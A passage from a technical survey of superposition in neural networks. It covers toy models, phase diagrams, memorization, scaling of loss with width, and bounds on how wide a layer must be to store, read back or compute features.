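However, the threshold of 3 does not necessarily apply to other models because, as Shi and colleagues stress, it depends on the task and on the assumption that features are centered on 0. Even in this model, whether a feature's kurtosis exceeds 3 depends on the distribution of its nonzero values as well as its sparsity. If those values follow a normal distribution, the kurtosis is 3/p, which exceeds 3 if the feature is ever inactive. If they are always +1 or −1, the kurtosis is 1/p, which exceeds 3 only if p is below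 1/3.

### The ReLU toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct its input features. Each feature is 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses d features into an m-dimensional vector h and estimates feature i as ReLU(⟨wᵢ, h⟩ + bᵢ), where bᵢ is a learned constant. The loss weights the squared error of each estimate by the feature's importance.

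In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, the network used its five dimensions for the five most important ones. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at first by arranging some of the less important ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU represented only the top five at every level of sparsity.

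Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by separating inputs according to how many features are active. When features are very sparse, most of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. On these inputs, the ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless, as it did for the opposite pair in the first section, and a negative bᵢ can do the same for small positive overlaps.

They then drew phase diagrams, maps of which arrangement training produces at each combination of sparsity and importance. The simplest one returns to two features in one dimension but lets their importance differ. Without the constants bᵢ, the losses are easy to calculate. Let the features have importances 1 and a, with a at most 1, and let each be active with probability p. Dropping the less important feature costs ap/3. Storing both in opposite directions costs (1 + a)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better when

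p < 2a/(1 + a)

With a = 0.5, the features share if each is active on less than two thirds of inputs, but with a = 0.1, they share only if each is active on less than about 18% of inputs. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the threshold, and the trained networks also showed sharp transitions.

A diagram of this kind compares only the arrangements on its list of candidates, so it can miss a better one. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath reported an exact calculation for the model without constants and found another arrangement, in which both features point in the same direction with a length near 1/√2. The network then estimates each feature as the average of the two. With equal importances, this works better than pointing them in opposite directions when each feature is active on more than about 58% of inputs.

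In larger networks, features that share dimensions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they varied the sparsity, the average number of dimensions per represented feature fell unevenly, staying close to 1 and then close to 1/2 over wide ranges. The capacities of individual features clustered at the values for tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons, and at 3/8, the value for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere.

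Some expected capacities, such as 3/5 for five features in three dimensions, did not appear. Five charges on a sphere form a triangle around the middle with one charge at each pole. The triangle and the pair of poles are perpendicular and don't interfere, so the networks showed capacities of 2/3 for features in the triangle and 1/2 for features at the poles.

As features become more unequal, these shapes first distort and then break. When five features in two dimensions were each active on 5% of inputs, they formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent pushed the other four away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature.

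As the allocation rule predicts, the ReLU model gives very important features more capacity and very unimportant ones none, like the model with squares. But a feature's capacity in the ReLU model stays near 1/2 over a large region, instead of changing smoothly with importance as it does in the model with squares. With six features in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues found that the ReLU model kept a feature in a shared dimension even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

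They trace the difference to the size of the mutually perpendicular groups that features form when total capacity is at its maximum. The capacities in each group add up to a whole number, and within a group, capacity is proportional to squared length. One large group allows any division of capacity, but that division then fixes the lengths. This suits the model with squares, whose best solution has nᵢ = λCᵢ anyway. The ReLU model apparently does better with many small groups, whose lengths can vary independently. Small groups are also easier to interpret, because a suitable rotation makes each neuron respond to only a few features.

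Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are partly a peculiarity of their toy model. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) repeated the analysis on toy versions of networks that send each input to a few specialized subnetworks, called experts. The individual experts had different phase diagrams from ordinary networks.

### Partial and full representation

Polygons describe a handful of features, but a language model may have millions. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) trained the ReLU model at different widths with 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 were active per input.

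Narrow layers represented only some of the features, with directions of length around 1, while the directions of the rest shrank almost to zero, even though all the features had identical statistics. As the width grew, the layer represented more features, until it represented all of them. The represented features outnumbered the dimensions at every width, so even the narrow layers were in superposition.

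The model with squares would never divide capacity so unequally among identical features when κ is above 3. We would expect this split if returns to capacity increase at first and diminish later. A little capacity is almost worthless when dozens of other active features drown out the signal, so a narrow layer does better by giving a useful amount to some features than by spreading its capacity across all of them.

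Guo and colleagues estimate the width at which the dropped group disappears by comparing two costs. Let E be the average number of active features. In their setup, dropping a feature costs about (4/3)E/d, whatever the width. If the layer represents every feature, the cost per feature is roughly

(2/3) · E² ln(d/E) / (md)

This second effect shrinks as the layer gets wider. The two effects become comparable when m is on the order of E·ln(d/E), which is about 265 for d = 10,000 and E = 50. The estimate leaves out a constant factor, but the trained networks followed the predicted dependence on E.

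Well below this critical width, dropped features cause most of the loss, so widening the layer reduces it only a little and doubling E doubles it. Well above the critical width, interference causes the loss, which falls as 1/m and roughly quadruples when E doubles.

Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others. The frequent features had less interference and higher leverage, which measures how well the best linear readout works. The overall loss fell, but the critical width rose because the rarest features were the last to receive any of the width. These results hold for moderate differences in frequency. The theory treats interference as normally distributed noise, which ignores the finer details of how the directions are arranged.

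### Storing examples instead of features

The networks described so far were all trained on an unlimited supply of new inputs. With a small training set, a network can reduce its loss by memorizing the examples, which then take up its capacity. Henighan, Carter and colleagues showed this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), using the ReLU model with only two dimensions and 10,000 features, each active on one input in a thousand.

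With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the examples' activation vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. Henighan and colleagues applied the capacity formula to these vectors and found that each of the T examples took up 2/T of a dimension. With many examples, the network instead arranged five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995.

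Between these extremes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean pattern, and error on new inputs was higher than at either extreme. More data can therefore make such a network worse before making it better, an effect researchers call double descent.

Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but his networks switched to representing features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the discrepancy. When he varied the sparsity, the switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. Changing the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, did not affect when the switch came. The pattern of roughly ten appearances per feature was less clear in networks with more dimensions.

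Jermyn also tried a training set of 30,000 examples in which one example appeared five times. The network stored that example alongside four features, in place of the usual fifth. Features and memorized examples evidently take up the same limited dimensions, so a direction in a trained layer may represent a memorized example rather than a general property of the input.

### Polysemantic neurons in a wide layer

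The allocation rule describes the best solution, but training doesn't always find it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studied the ReLU model with two dimensions and very sparse features. During training, the model moved abruptly through a sequence of polygon arrangements. If training stops early or gets stuck, the network can keep a suboptimal arrangement.

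Random initial weights can also leave neurons polysemantic when the network is wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues describe 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues on such networks, which have at least as many neurons as features. The initial weights can lead training to assign several features to the same neuron, and noise during training or a penalty that favors sparse activations can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

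If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 50 pairs would share a neuron. With 1,000 neurons, there would still be about five such pairs. Real training isn't this random, but the example suggests that adding a few spare neurons would not prevent such collisions.

Such collisions are one more reason to treat counts of polysemantic neurons as weak evidence of superposition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that responded most strongly to each class in a dataset. For the two classes of IMDB film reviews, the selections overlapped by more than 60%. This might reflect superposition or initialization, but a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would also appear in both selections. Similarly, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that seem to show a neuron responding to several concepts may all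 contain the same word in different senses.

### How loss falls with width

If a narrow layer causes interference between features, the loss should fall predictably as the layer gets wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, worked out this relationship for the ReLU model. They made the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^α. Word frequencies in ordinary language follow such a law with α close to 1. They also added a term to the training procedure that pulled the length of each feature direction toward either 0 or 1, which let them control how many features the network represented.

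When the network represents only the m most common features, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it drops. The loss follows a power law in m only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. If their exponent α is above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), so at α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

When the network represents every feature, the loss comes from interference. Suppose that d directions of length 1 share the layer equally, so that each has a capacity of m/d. By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of one direction with all d directions, itself included, add up to d/m. Subtracting 1 for the overlap with itself and dividing by the d − 1 others gives the average squared overlap:

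(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

This is close to 1/m when d is much larger than m. Squared error grows with the square of the overlap, so the loss should also fall as 1/m, and doubling the width should halve the loss.

The trained toy models followed this prediction for a wide range of frequency distributions, though not for very uneven ones. Liu and colleagues found that the loss falls roughly as 1/m raised to the power max{1, 2(α − 1)}, so the exponent exceeds 1 when α is above 1.5. They suggest that only about m²/2 directions can have small overlaps with one another, and that when frequencies are very uneven, the rare features beyond that number determine the loss. They observed the rule as a whole in experiments but have not derived it.

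They then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. To the models' losses they fitted the formula

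loss = c/m^β + constant

where the constant allows for the part of language that no model can predict. The fitted exponent β was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on the Chinchilla models they inferred a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both values are slightly below 1. They give the theory some support, but they don't show that interference between features causes the loss. Part of the evidence would also fit many other theories, since even randomly chosen directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Superposition also isn't the only possible explanation for a loss that falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which the loss falls this way because many parameters do the same job and their errors average out, although they think this explanation applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

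It is also uncertain whether the result for tokens extends to features in general. The output matrix has one direction per token, but the layers before it presumably represent many properties that are not tokens, and the analysis doesn't measure interference among those. Wider language models also usually have more layers, so a fit to models that grow in both ways cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues expect the loss due to limited depth to shrink at a similar rate to the loss due to limited width when designers balance the two well, but they do not know how the loss due to limited depth varies with the number of layers.

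Shi and colleagues conclude that the match in exponents is a reason to test the mechanism directly. Researchers could change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the measured interference predicts the resulting change in loss.

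## How wide a layer must be for its features to be read back

When features outnumber dimensions, their directions must overlap, and the minimum overlap depends only on the number of features d and the width m. The width a layer needs also depends on the readout, the number of active features, and whether the readout must work for every combination of active features or only for most of them.

### The least possible overlap

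Suppose that all directions have length 1, and put their inner products into a d × d matrix, WᵀW. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues add up to d. The directions span at most m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues are nonzero. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and this sum is smallest when m eigenvalues are equal. Each is then d/m, and their squares add up to d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps between different features:

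Σ_{i≠j} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

The sum has d(d − 1) terms, and the largest term is at least as big as the average. At least one pair of features therefore satisfies the Welch bound:

|⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For 512 features in 64 dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least 512 × 448/64 = 3,584. The average over the 512 × 511 terms is therefore at least about 0.0137, so some pair must overlap by at least 0.117.

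Borobia and colleagues prove that the same limits apply to the overlaps between readouts and feature directions when the two differ, as long as each readout gives its own feature a weight of 1. This condition rules out reducing the interference just by shrinking the weights, which would shrink the signal equally.

Shi and colleagues use these overlaps to calculate reconstruction errors for independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. If each feature is read out along its own direction, the expected squared errors add up to the total squared overlap. In the example, that is at least 3,584, or 7 per feature, while always outputting 0 would give an error of 1 per feature.

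The best linear readout does only slightly better. Its R² for each feature equals that feature's leverage, and the leverages add up to at most m, so the total error is at least d − m = 448, an average of 0.875 per feature. When the feature directions are spread evenly over the layer, the improvement comes entirely from multiplying each original estimate by m/d, here 1/8.

### Exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions

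The Welch bound allows a very large number of directions if small overlaps are acceptable. As the number of directions d grows, the bound on their largest overlap only approaches 1/√m, where m is the layer's width. For a width of 4,096, this limit is about 0.016.

Random directions show how many can fit. The inner product of two random unit vectors has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m, and the probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2). There are about d²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most about d²·exp(−mμ²/2). If this is below 1, some set of d directions has no overlap above μ. It is enough that

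d < exp(mμ²/4)

With μ = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192. Doubling the width squares the number.

However, small overlaps between pairs of directions do not guarantee that features can be read back from a sum of their directions. Suppose 20 features are active with value 1, and each overlaps a 21st, inactive feature by 0.1. Reading the 21st feature along its own direction gives 2, although its true value is 0. The overlaps would often have different signs and partly cancel, but a guarantee for every combination of active features has to cover the cases where they don't.

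### One linear readout for every combination

Garg and colleagues found that a layer's width must grow almost as fast as k² if one fixed linear readout has to recover all features whenever at most k are active. Each feature can take any value between −1 and 1, and the readout's estimate of it may be off by at most ε.

Their upper bound uses nearly perpendicular directions. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features cause an interference of less than ε, even if all their contributions have the same sign. Random directions achieve this with a width on the order of

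(k²/ε²)·log d

Doubling k halves the permitted overlap, which quadruples the width. The number of features matters much less because it enters only through its logarithm.

To prove that no choice of directions and readouts could do much better, Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of overlaps between readouts and directions. This matrix has rank at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a matrix needs a high rank if all its off-diagonal entries are small. If the layer is too narrow, every group of about d/(4k) features therefore contains a pair with an overlap above ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some feature to receive interference above ε/k from at least 2k others. At least k of those contributions have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly these k features produces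 an error above ε.

The resulting lower bound on the width is on the order of

(k²/log k)·log(d/k)

Shi and colleagues state the bound for ε below 1/2, k at least 2 and at most on the order of log d, and d large enough. Doubling k multiplies the bound by a little less than 4.

The k² remains even if the readout uses a ReLU with an adjustable constant. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for features that are either present or absent, even when the readout only has to put the two cases on opposite sides of a threshold. The opposite pair from the first section is consistent with this, because its ReLU readout fails when both features are active.

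A threshold for telling active features from inactive ones can fail when too many are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7 in size, which equals the Welch bound. Suppose each feature is 1 or 0 and is read along its own direction. With three active features, an inactive feature reads at most 3/7 and an active one at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold of 4/7 separates them. With four, an inactive feature can reach 4/7 and an active one can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination.

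Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that arrangements with equal overlaps and more than m + 1 features contain such combinations. In general, the number of active features that these arrangements can always handle grows as √m, which is equivalent to the k² requirement.

### Most combinations need much less width

The same 50 features often remain readable when more of them are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with six active features, where a threshold of 6/7 identifies all six and no others. The worst combinations are rare because they require many overlaps with the same unfavorable sign.

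If features have random directions in a layer of width m, each of the k active features contributes interference of about 1/√m, with a random sign. The contributions partly cancel, so their sum is typically √k times the size of one contribution rather than k times. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) puts the interference in a single readout at about √(k/m). Keeping this below a fixed tolerance requires a width proportional to k rather than k².

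Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this precise for all d readouts at once. He assumes random directions and a set of at most k active features, chosen without regard to those directions. Without noise, every estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2d/δ)

If the failure probability δ is 1%, a single randomly drawn layer also fails, on average, on at most 1% of the possible combinations.

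Suppose a layer represents a million features, 20 of them are active at once, and errors must stay below 1/2 so that a threshold can separate present features from absent ones. Vompa's formula gives a width of about 3,060 for δ = 1%. The pairwise-overlap argument gives about 103,000 for a 99% chance that a random set of directions works for every combination. With 40 active features, the widths rise to about 6,120 and 413,000.

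These results are consistent with the large errors of linear readouts calculated above, because R² compares the error with how much the feature varies over all inputs, whereas a threshold only has to distinguish 0 from 1. With a width of 3,060 and a million features, the average R² of the best linear readout would be only about 0.003 if the features were uncorrelated, yet a threshold recovers the right features on 99% of combinations. Each feature is active on only 20 inputs in a million, so its variance is about 0.00002. The interference has a variance of about 20/3,060, or 0.0065, which is more than 300 times as large. But this is a typical error of only about 0.08, well below the threshold of 1/2.

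Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for evenly spread directions with small overlaps. When each feature is active independently with the same probability, a ReLU readout usually identifies all active features if their expected number is well below m/log d.

Trained layers may do worse than random ones. For the 40 dictionaries and weight matrices described earlier, Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before at least one has no reliable linear readout. All 40 reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions of the same number and width. This result concerns the worst feature on the worst combinations, so it does not show that typical readouts also fail. But it suggests that the formulas for random directions are optimistic for language models.

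### Searching for the sparsest explanation

A readout that searches for a sparse explanation of the activation vector can handle every combination with much less width. The standard method, basis pursuit, considers all lists of feature values that would produce the observed vector h and chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Shi and colleagues cite work by Candès and colleagues from 2006, which shows that this can recover every combination of up to k active features exactly when the width is on the order of

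k·log(d/k)

The proof uses a condition called restricted isometry, which means the layer roughly preserves the length of every list of feature values with at most 2k nonzero entries. Suppose two different lists, each with at most k nonzero entries, produced the same h. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and the layer would map it to zero. This contradicts the condition, so only one list with at most k nonzero entries can produce h. A slightly stronger version of the condition ensures that basis pursuit finds that list.

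Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability if m is large enough. For one choice of 2k features, the probability of failure falls exponentially with m. There are roughly (d/k)^(2k) such choices, and the logarithm of this number is proportional to k·log(d/k), so a width of order k·log(d/k) makes it unlikely that any of them fails. Doubling k slightly less than doubles the required width. With a million features, going from 20 to 40 active ones multiplies it by about 1.9.

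The layer can be narrower because the readout is more complicated. A linear readout uses the same weights on every input, so it has to tolerate interference from whichever features are active. Basis pursuit works out which features are active and accounts for their contributions together. Vompa points out that the encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder takes only one step, so it has much the same limits as a linear readout. A network that uses several layers to search for the active features could in principle store features that such an autoencoder would miss.

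### Combinations that no readout can separate

In the triangle, the three directions at 120 degrees cancel when their features are equally active, so adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves h unchanged. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) both give h = (1/3, 0). No readout, however powerful, can tell them apart, because it receives the same two numbers in both cases.

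If at most two of the three colors can be present and their values cannot be negative, each combination of values produces a different vector h. Allowing negative values means that different combinations can again produce the same h, even with at most two colors present. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same h because the first two directions add up to the opposite of the third.

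The same argument gives a limit for any layer with more features than dimensions. Any m + 1 directions have a weighted sum, with weights that are not all zero, that equals zero. If features can take any positive or negative value and more than m/2 can be active, splitting this sum in two gives two different lists of feature values that produce the same h. Sparse search therefore cannot work at that level of activity, whatever the directions are.

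### Numerical precision

This limit does not apply to features that are only present or absent. As the example with binary digits showed, one number with enough precision can store many such features, so width alone does not limit how many an unrestricted readout could recover.

With finite precision, counting gives a minimum width. There are about 2^338 ways to choose 20 active features out of a million. If each coordinate holds at most 8 bits, the layer needs at least 338/8 dimensions, which rounds up to 43. The following table compares this minimum with the other widths for a million features:

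| Readout | Width for 20 active features | Width for 40 active features |
|---|---|---|
| One linear readout, every combination | 103,000 is enough | 413,000 is enough |
| One linear readout, 99% of combinations | 3,060 is enough | 6,120 is enough |
| Sparse search, every combination | 216 times a constant | 405 times the same constant |
| Any readout, 8 bits per coordinate | at least 43 | at least 80 |

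The first two rows use random directions and an error below 1/2. The constant in the third row depends on how closely the layer must preserve lengths.

Readouts that pack information this tightly are fragile because a small error in one coordinate can change many features at once. Linear readouts are much more tolerant. Vompa finds that the noise they can tolerate in each coordinate falls only as 1/√(log d) as the number of features grows. But noise takes up part of the permitted error, leaving less for interference.

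### How many directions fit in real models

Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, a direction's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15. With a hundred times as many directions, this average rises only to about 0.18. In 8,192 dimensions, it would be only about 0.08 even with ten trillion random directions, so a wide layer can hold far more directions with less overlap than a narrow one.

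Getting a number for a particular model requires deciding how much overlap the model can tolerate. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates this from token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text at a language model's input. It sets the permitted overlap ε to the mean of all pairwise cosine similarities plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, this gives ε = 0.0645.

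A formula fitted to random directions then allows only about 277 directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that training packs directions much more efficiently than random placement does. To imitate this packing, Guha adjusted sets of up to 32,000 directions to minimize their largest overlap, and fitted new formulas to the results. One of them gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

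Optimizing the placement of directions can reduce their overlap. According to the fitted formulas, the largest overlap among 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.088 when they are random and 0.025 after optimization. The Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap, is 0.015.

The comparison with the vocabulary is less convincing. In a normal distribution, about 2% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would be more than ten million pairs with an overlap above ε, whereas the formula for 277 directions allows none. The token embeddings therefore don't show that training works better than random placement.

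The figure of 40 million is also very uncertain, because it is extrapolated far beyond the 32,000 directions in the experiments. A simpler formula that Guha fitted matches the same data almost as well but gives about 2.2 billion directions for the same model.

The estimate depends even more on ε than on width. At a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases Guha's estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Increasing the width from 2,048 to 3,072 at ε = 0.09 raises it only from 20 million to 600 million. Guha considers the absolute numbers unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. Such comparisons still assume that features tolerate the same overlap as token embeddings, which nobody has tested. In some models, most of which use the same matrix for input and output tokens, ε is above 0.2, where the formula no longer gives a meaningful limit.

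Even an accurate figure would be an upper limit on the number of available directions, and the number of features could be much smaller. Most of these directions may not represent a feature after training, and later layers may not use them. Tokens also take up some of the directions, about 64,000 in Llama 2 7B if input and output tokens have separate ones. Features that a layer does represent may contribute little to its activity. Bereska and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most of the 1,000 are rarely active.

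A limit on pairwise overlap also does not account for how many features are active at once. At a width of 4,096, with errors below 1/2 on 99% of combinations, Vompa's formula guarantees about 660 million readable features when 20 are active, but only about 1,800 when 40 are active, which is fewer than the layer has dimensions. The formula is conservative, so the true numbers are probably higher, but an estimate of how many features a language model can store is of little use without an estimate of how many are active at once.

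## How wide a layer must be to compute a feature

A feature stored in a layer is useful only if earlier layers can compute its value and later layers can use that value. Either step can fail even when the layer has plenty of dimensions to represent the feature.

To see how later layers can fail, suppose that the last layer of a language model represents a person's age along one direction, and that the next word is either "works" or "doesn't". The model gives each word a score that depends linearly on the layer's activations. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities equals the difference between the scores, so as a function of age it is a straight line:

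ln(P("works") / P("doesn't")) = α · age + β

The true ratio rises in early adulthood and falls around retirement, which no choice of α and β can reproduce. With one direction for the years since a person turned 18 and another for the years since they turned 65, the ratio could at least rise and then fall. Age, which people describe with one number, would then take up two directions. If more nonlinear layers followed, they could compute both quantities from a single direction. The number of directions a concept needs in a layer therefore depends partly on how much computation comes afterwards. A feature that is only present or absent needs just one direction, because one direction can produce any fixed change in the scores.

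Earlier layers have to compute the feature. Take the logical AND of two binary features x and y, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Any weighted sum of x, y and a constant is off by at least 1/4 on one or more of the four possible inputs. But a single ReLU neuron computes the AND exactly, as ReLU(x + y − 1).

A layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with one neuron per pair, but for 1,000 features that takes 499,500 neurons. Storing the results takes much less width, because few ANDs are active at once. When four features are active, for example, only six ANDs are.

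### Counting the functions a network can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, showed that computing many ANDs can require far more width than storing them. In their task, a network receives d features and computes d′ outputs, each the AND of two features. A list specifies the pair for each output. The architecture is the same for every list, and only the weights change.

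Different lists require different weights, because a network with the same weights always computes the same function. There are d′! ways to order d′ pairs, so the weights need at least log₂(d′!) bits, or roughly d′·log₂(d′/e). A network with c weight matrices of size m × m and b bits per weight has cbm² bits. This gives

d′·log₂(d′/e) ≤ cbm²

If the depth and precision are fixed, the number of outputs d′ can therefore grow no faster than m²/log m, where m is the width. So the width must grow at least as fast as √(d′·log d′).

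For example, two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices with 8-bit weights contain 16 million bits, enough to compute at most about 870,000 outputs. According to Vompa's formula from the previous section, a layer of the same width can store about 7 × 10²⁴ features if two are active at once and a threshold must recover them on 99% of combinations. With eight active features, the formula guarantees only about 30,000, so storage's advantage over computation depends heavily on sparsity.

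The bound grows at the same rate even if the network is wrong on almost half of the test inputs. Adler and Shavit prove this by choosing lists whose correct answers differ on many inputs, as in an error-correcting code. The network's outputs then identify which list it is computing, even when some outputs are wrong.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every list. A network built for one list can be much smaller. Shi and colleagues add that the test inputs in the proof each activate one of the listed pairs. If the test included all pairs of features and the list was short, a network that always output "no" would be right almost every time. The bound is also weaker if the outputs may appear in any order, and it doesn't cover continuous features.

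Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with a width on the order of √d′·log d′. Most outputs get their own small random set of neurons, called an output channel, and both of the output's inputs connect to every neuron in it. Each of these neurons computes the AND of the two inputs, and averaging over the channel reduces the interference from other channels that share some of its neurons. Inputs that appear in many outputs would activate too many channels, so the construction treats them separately.

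This construction assumes that at most two inputs are active. For k active inputs, its width grows by a factor on the order of k·2ᵏ·log d. Increasing k from 2 to 20 raises k·2ᵏ from 8 to about 21 million, so the construction is practical only for extremely sparse inputs.

### Sharing neurons among all pairs

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that have to compute the AND of every pair of features at once. The counting argument does not limit this task, because the task consists of a single function.

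One construction connects each neuron to a random selection of the inputs, with weight 1, and subtracts 1 from the total, so the neuron is positive whenever at least two of its inputs are active. The construction reads the AND of a pair of inputs by averaging the outputs of all neurons connected to both inputs.

Suppose that there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and that each neuron connects to each input with a probability of 5%. A neuron then has about 50 inputs, which form 1,225 pairs, so its output alone says little about any one of them. But each pair shares about 25 neurons, and few other pairs share the same ones. If four inputs are active, the average readings are:

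| Active members of the pair | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1.10 | 1 |
| one | 0.15 | 0 |
| neither | 0.01 | 0 |

The error is largest when only one member of the pair is active, because a shared neuron then needs just one other active input to become positive. Readings for particular pairs typically differ from these averages by less than 0.1, so a threshold of 1/2 gives the right answer for almost all pairs. The layer has about one-fiftieth as many neurons as a layer with one neuron per pair. Extracting all the answers still takes 499,500 separate readouts, which the width does not include.

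The formal guarantee is much more expensive. For a fixed number of active inputs, Hänni and colleagues prove that an error of at most ε on every pair and every input is possible with a width on the order of

(log d)⁸/ε²

This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. But as Shi and colleagues point out, (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. For 1,000 features it is about 97 million, nearly 200 times the number of neurons needed for one per pair. The formula omits a constant factor, so neither number is a prediction. The theorem describes how the width grows as d becomes very large, and it is of almost no use for layers with a few thousand neurons.

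If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width grows roughly as √d. Interference from the stored inputs then adds to the interference between pairs.

Errors can also build up when one such layer feeds into another. Hänni and colleagues construct an example in which a threshold can separate inputs with each of two features from inputs without it, but no further layer of ReLU neurons makes the features' AND separable. They therefore alternate computing layers with error-correcting layers, which push each value back toward 0 or 1. They estimate that such networks can imitate deep circuits with d logic gates per layer using a width of about d^(2/3)·k², ignoring logarithmic factors.

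There is some evidence that language models correct errors too. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slightly altering the activations changed the output little, though they consider this weak evidence. Borobia and colleagues mention signs of error correction for specific features in newer experiments on large language models.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of input features from a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights. So if a probe recovers the AND of two concepts from a trained network, that is weak evidence that the network computes it for a purpose.

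### How much wider the stored layer must be for ANDs

The layer that stores the inputs must also be wide enough. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the required width when a separate threshold unit computes the AND of each pair of inputs. The calculation assumes that feature directions are random and that k of the d features are active, each with value 1.

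The unit for a pair adds the readings along its two feature directions and compares the sum with a threshold θ. Without interference, the sum is 2, 1 or 0. Each reading has interference of typical size √(k/m), where m is the width. The largest values among the k active and the d − k inactive features are about

A = √(k/m)·√(2 ln k) and B = √(k/m)·√(2 ln(d − k))

In the worst case with one active member, the sum is about 1 + A + B, which must stay below θ. With both members active, it can fall to about 2 − 2A, which must stay above θ. A suitable threshold exists if 3A + B is below 1, so the required width is about

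k·(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(d − k)))²

Recovering the features themselves requires only that A + B is below 1, which replaces the 3 in this formula with a 1. Li and colleagues prove that both formulas are sharp. As k and d/k grow, a layer slightly wider than the formula specifies almost always gives only correct outputs, and a slightly narrower one almost never does.

For a million features with 20 active, the formulas give about 1,190 dimensions to recover the features and 3,180 to compute their ANDs. With a threshold of 3/2, halfway between the two correct sums, the ANDs need about 4,750. A higher threshold reduces this number because inactive features far outnumber active ones, so the largest errors make an AND look true when it is false. All these numbers are rough because the formulas are exact only in the limit.

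The required width also depends on how one counts errors. If ln k is much smaller than ln d, the four thresholds simplify to:

| Requirement | θ = 3/2 | Best θ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors close to 0 | 16k·ln d | 4k·ln d |
| All outputs almost always correct | 8k·ln d | 2k·ln d |

The expected number of errors can be large even when errors almost never happen. If one inactive feature has an unusually high reading, its pairs with many of the active features can all fail together. In one simulated setting, Li and colleagues found no errors in 4,096 trials, although the calculated average was about 3 × 10¹⁹ errors per trial. (The number of features in that setting was 1,024⁶⁴, far beyond any real network.)

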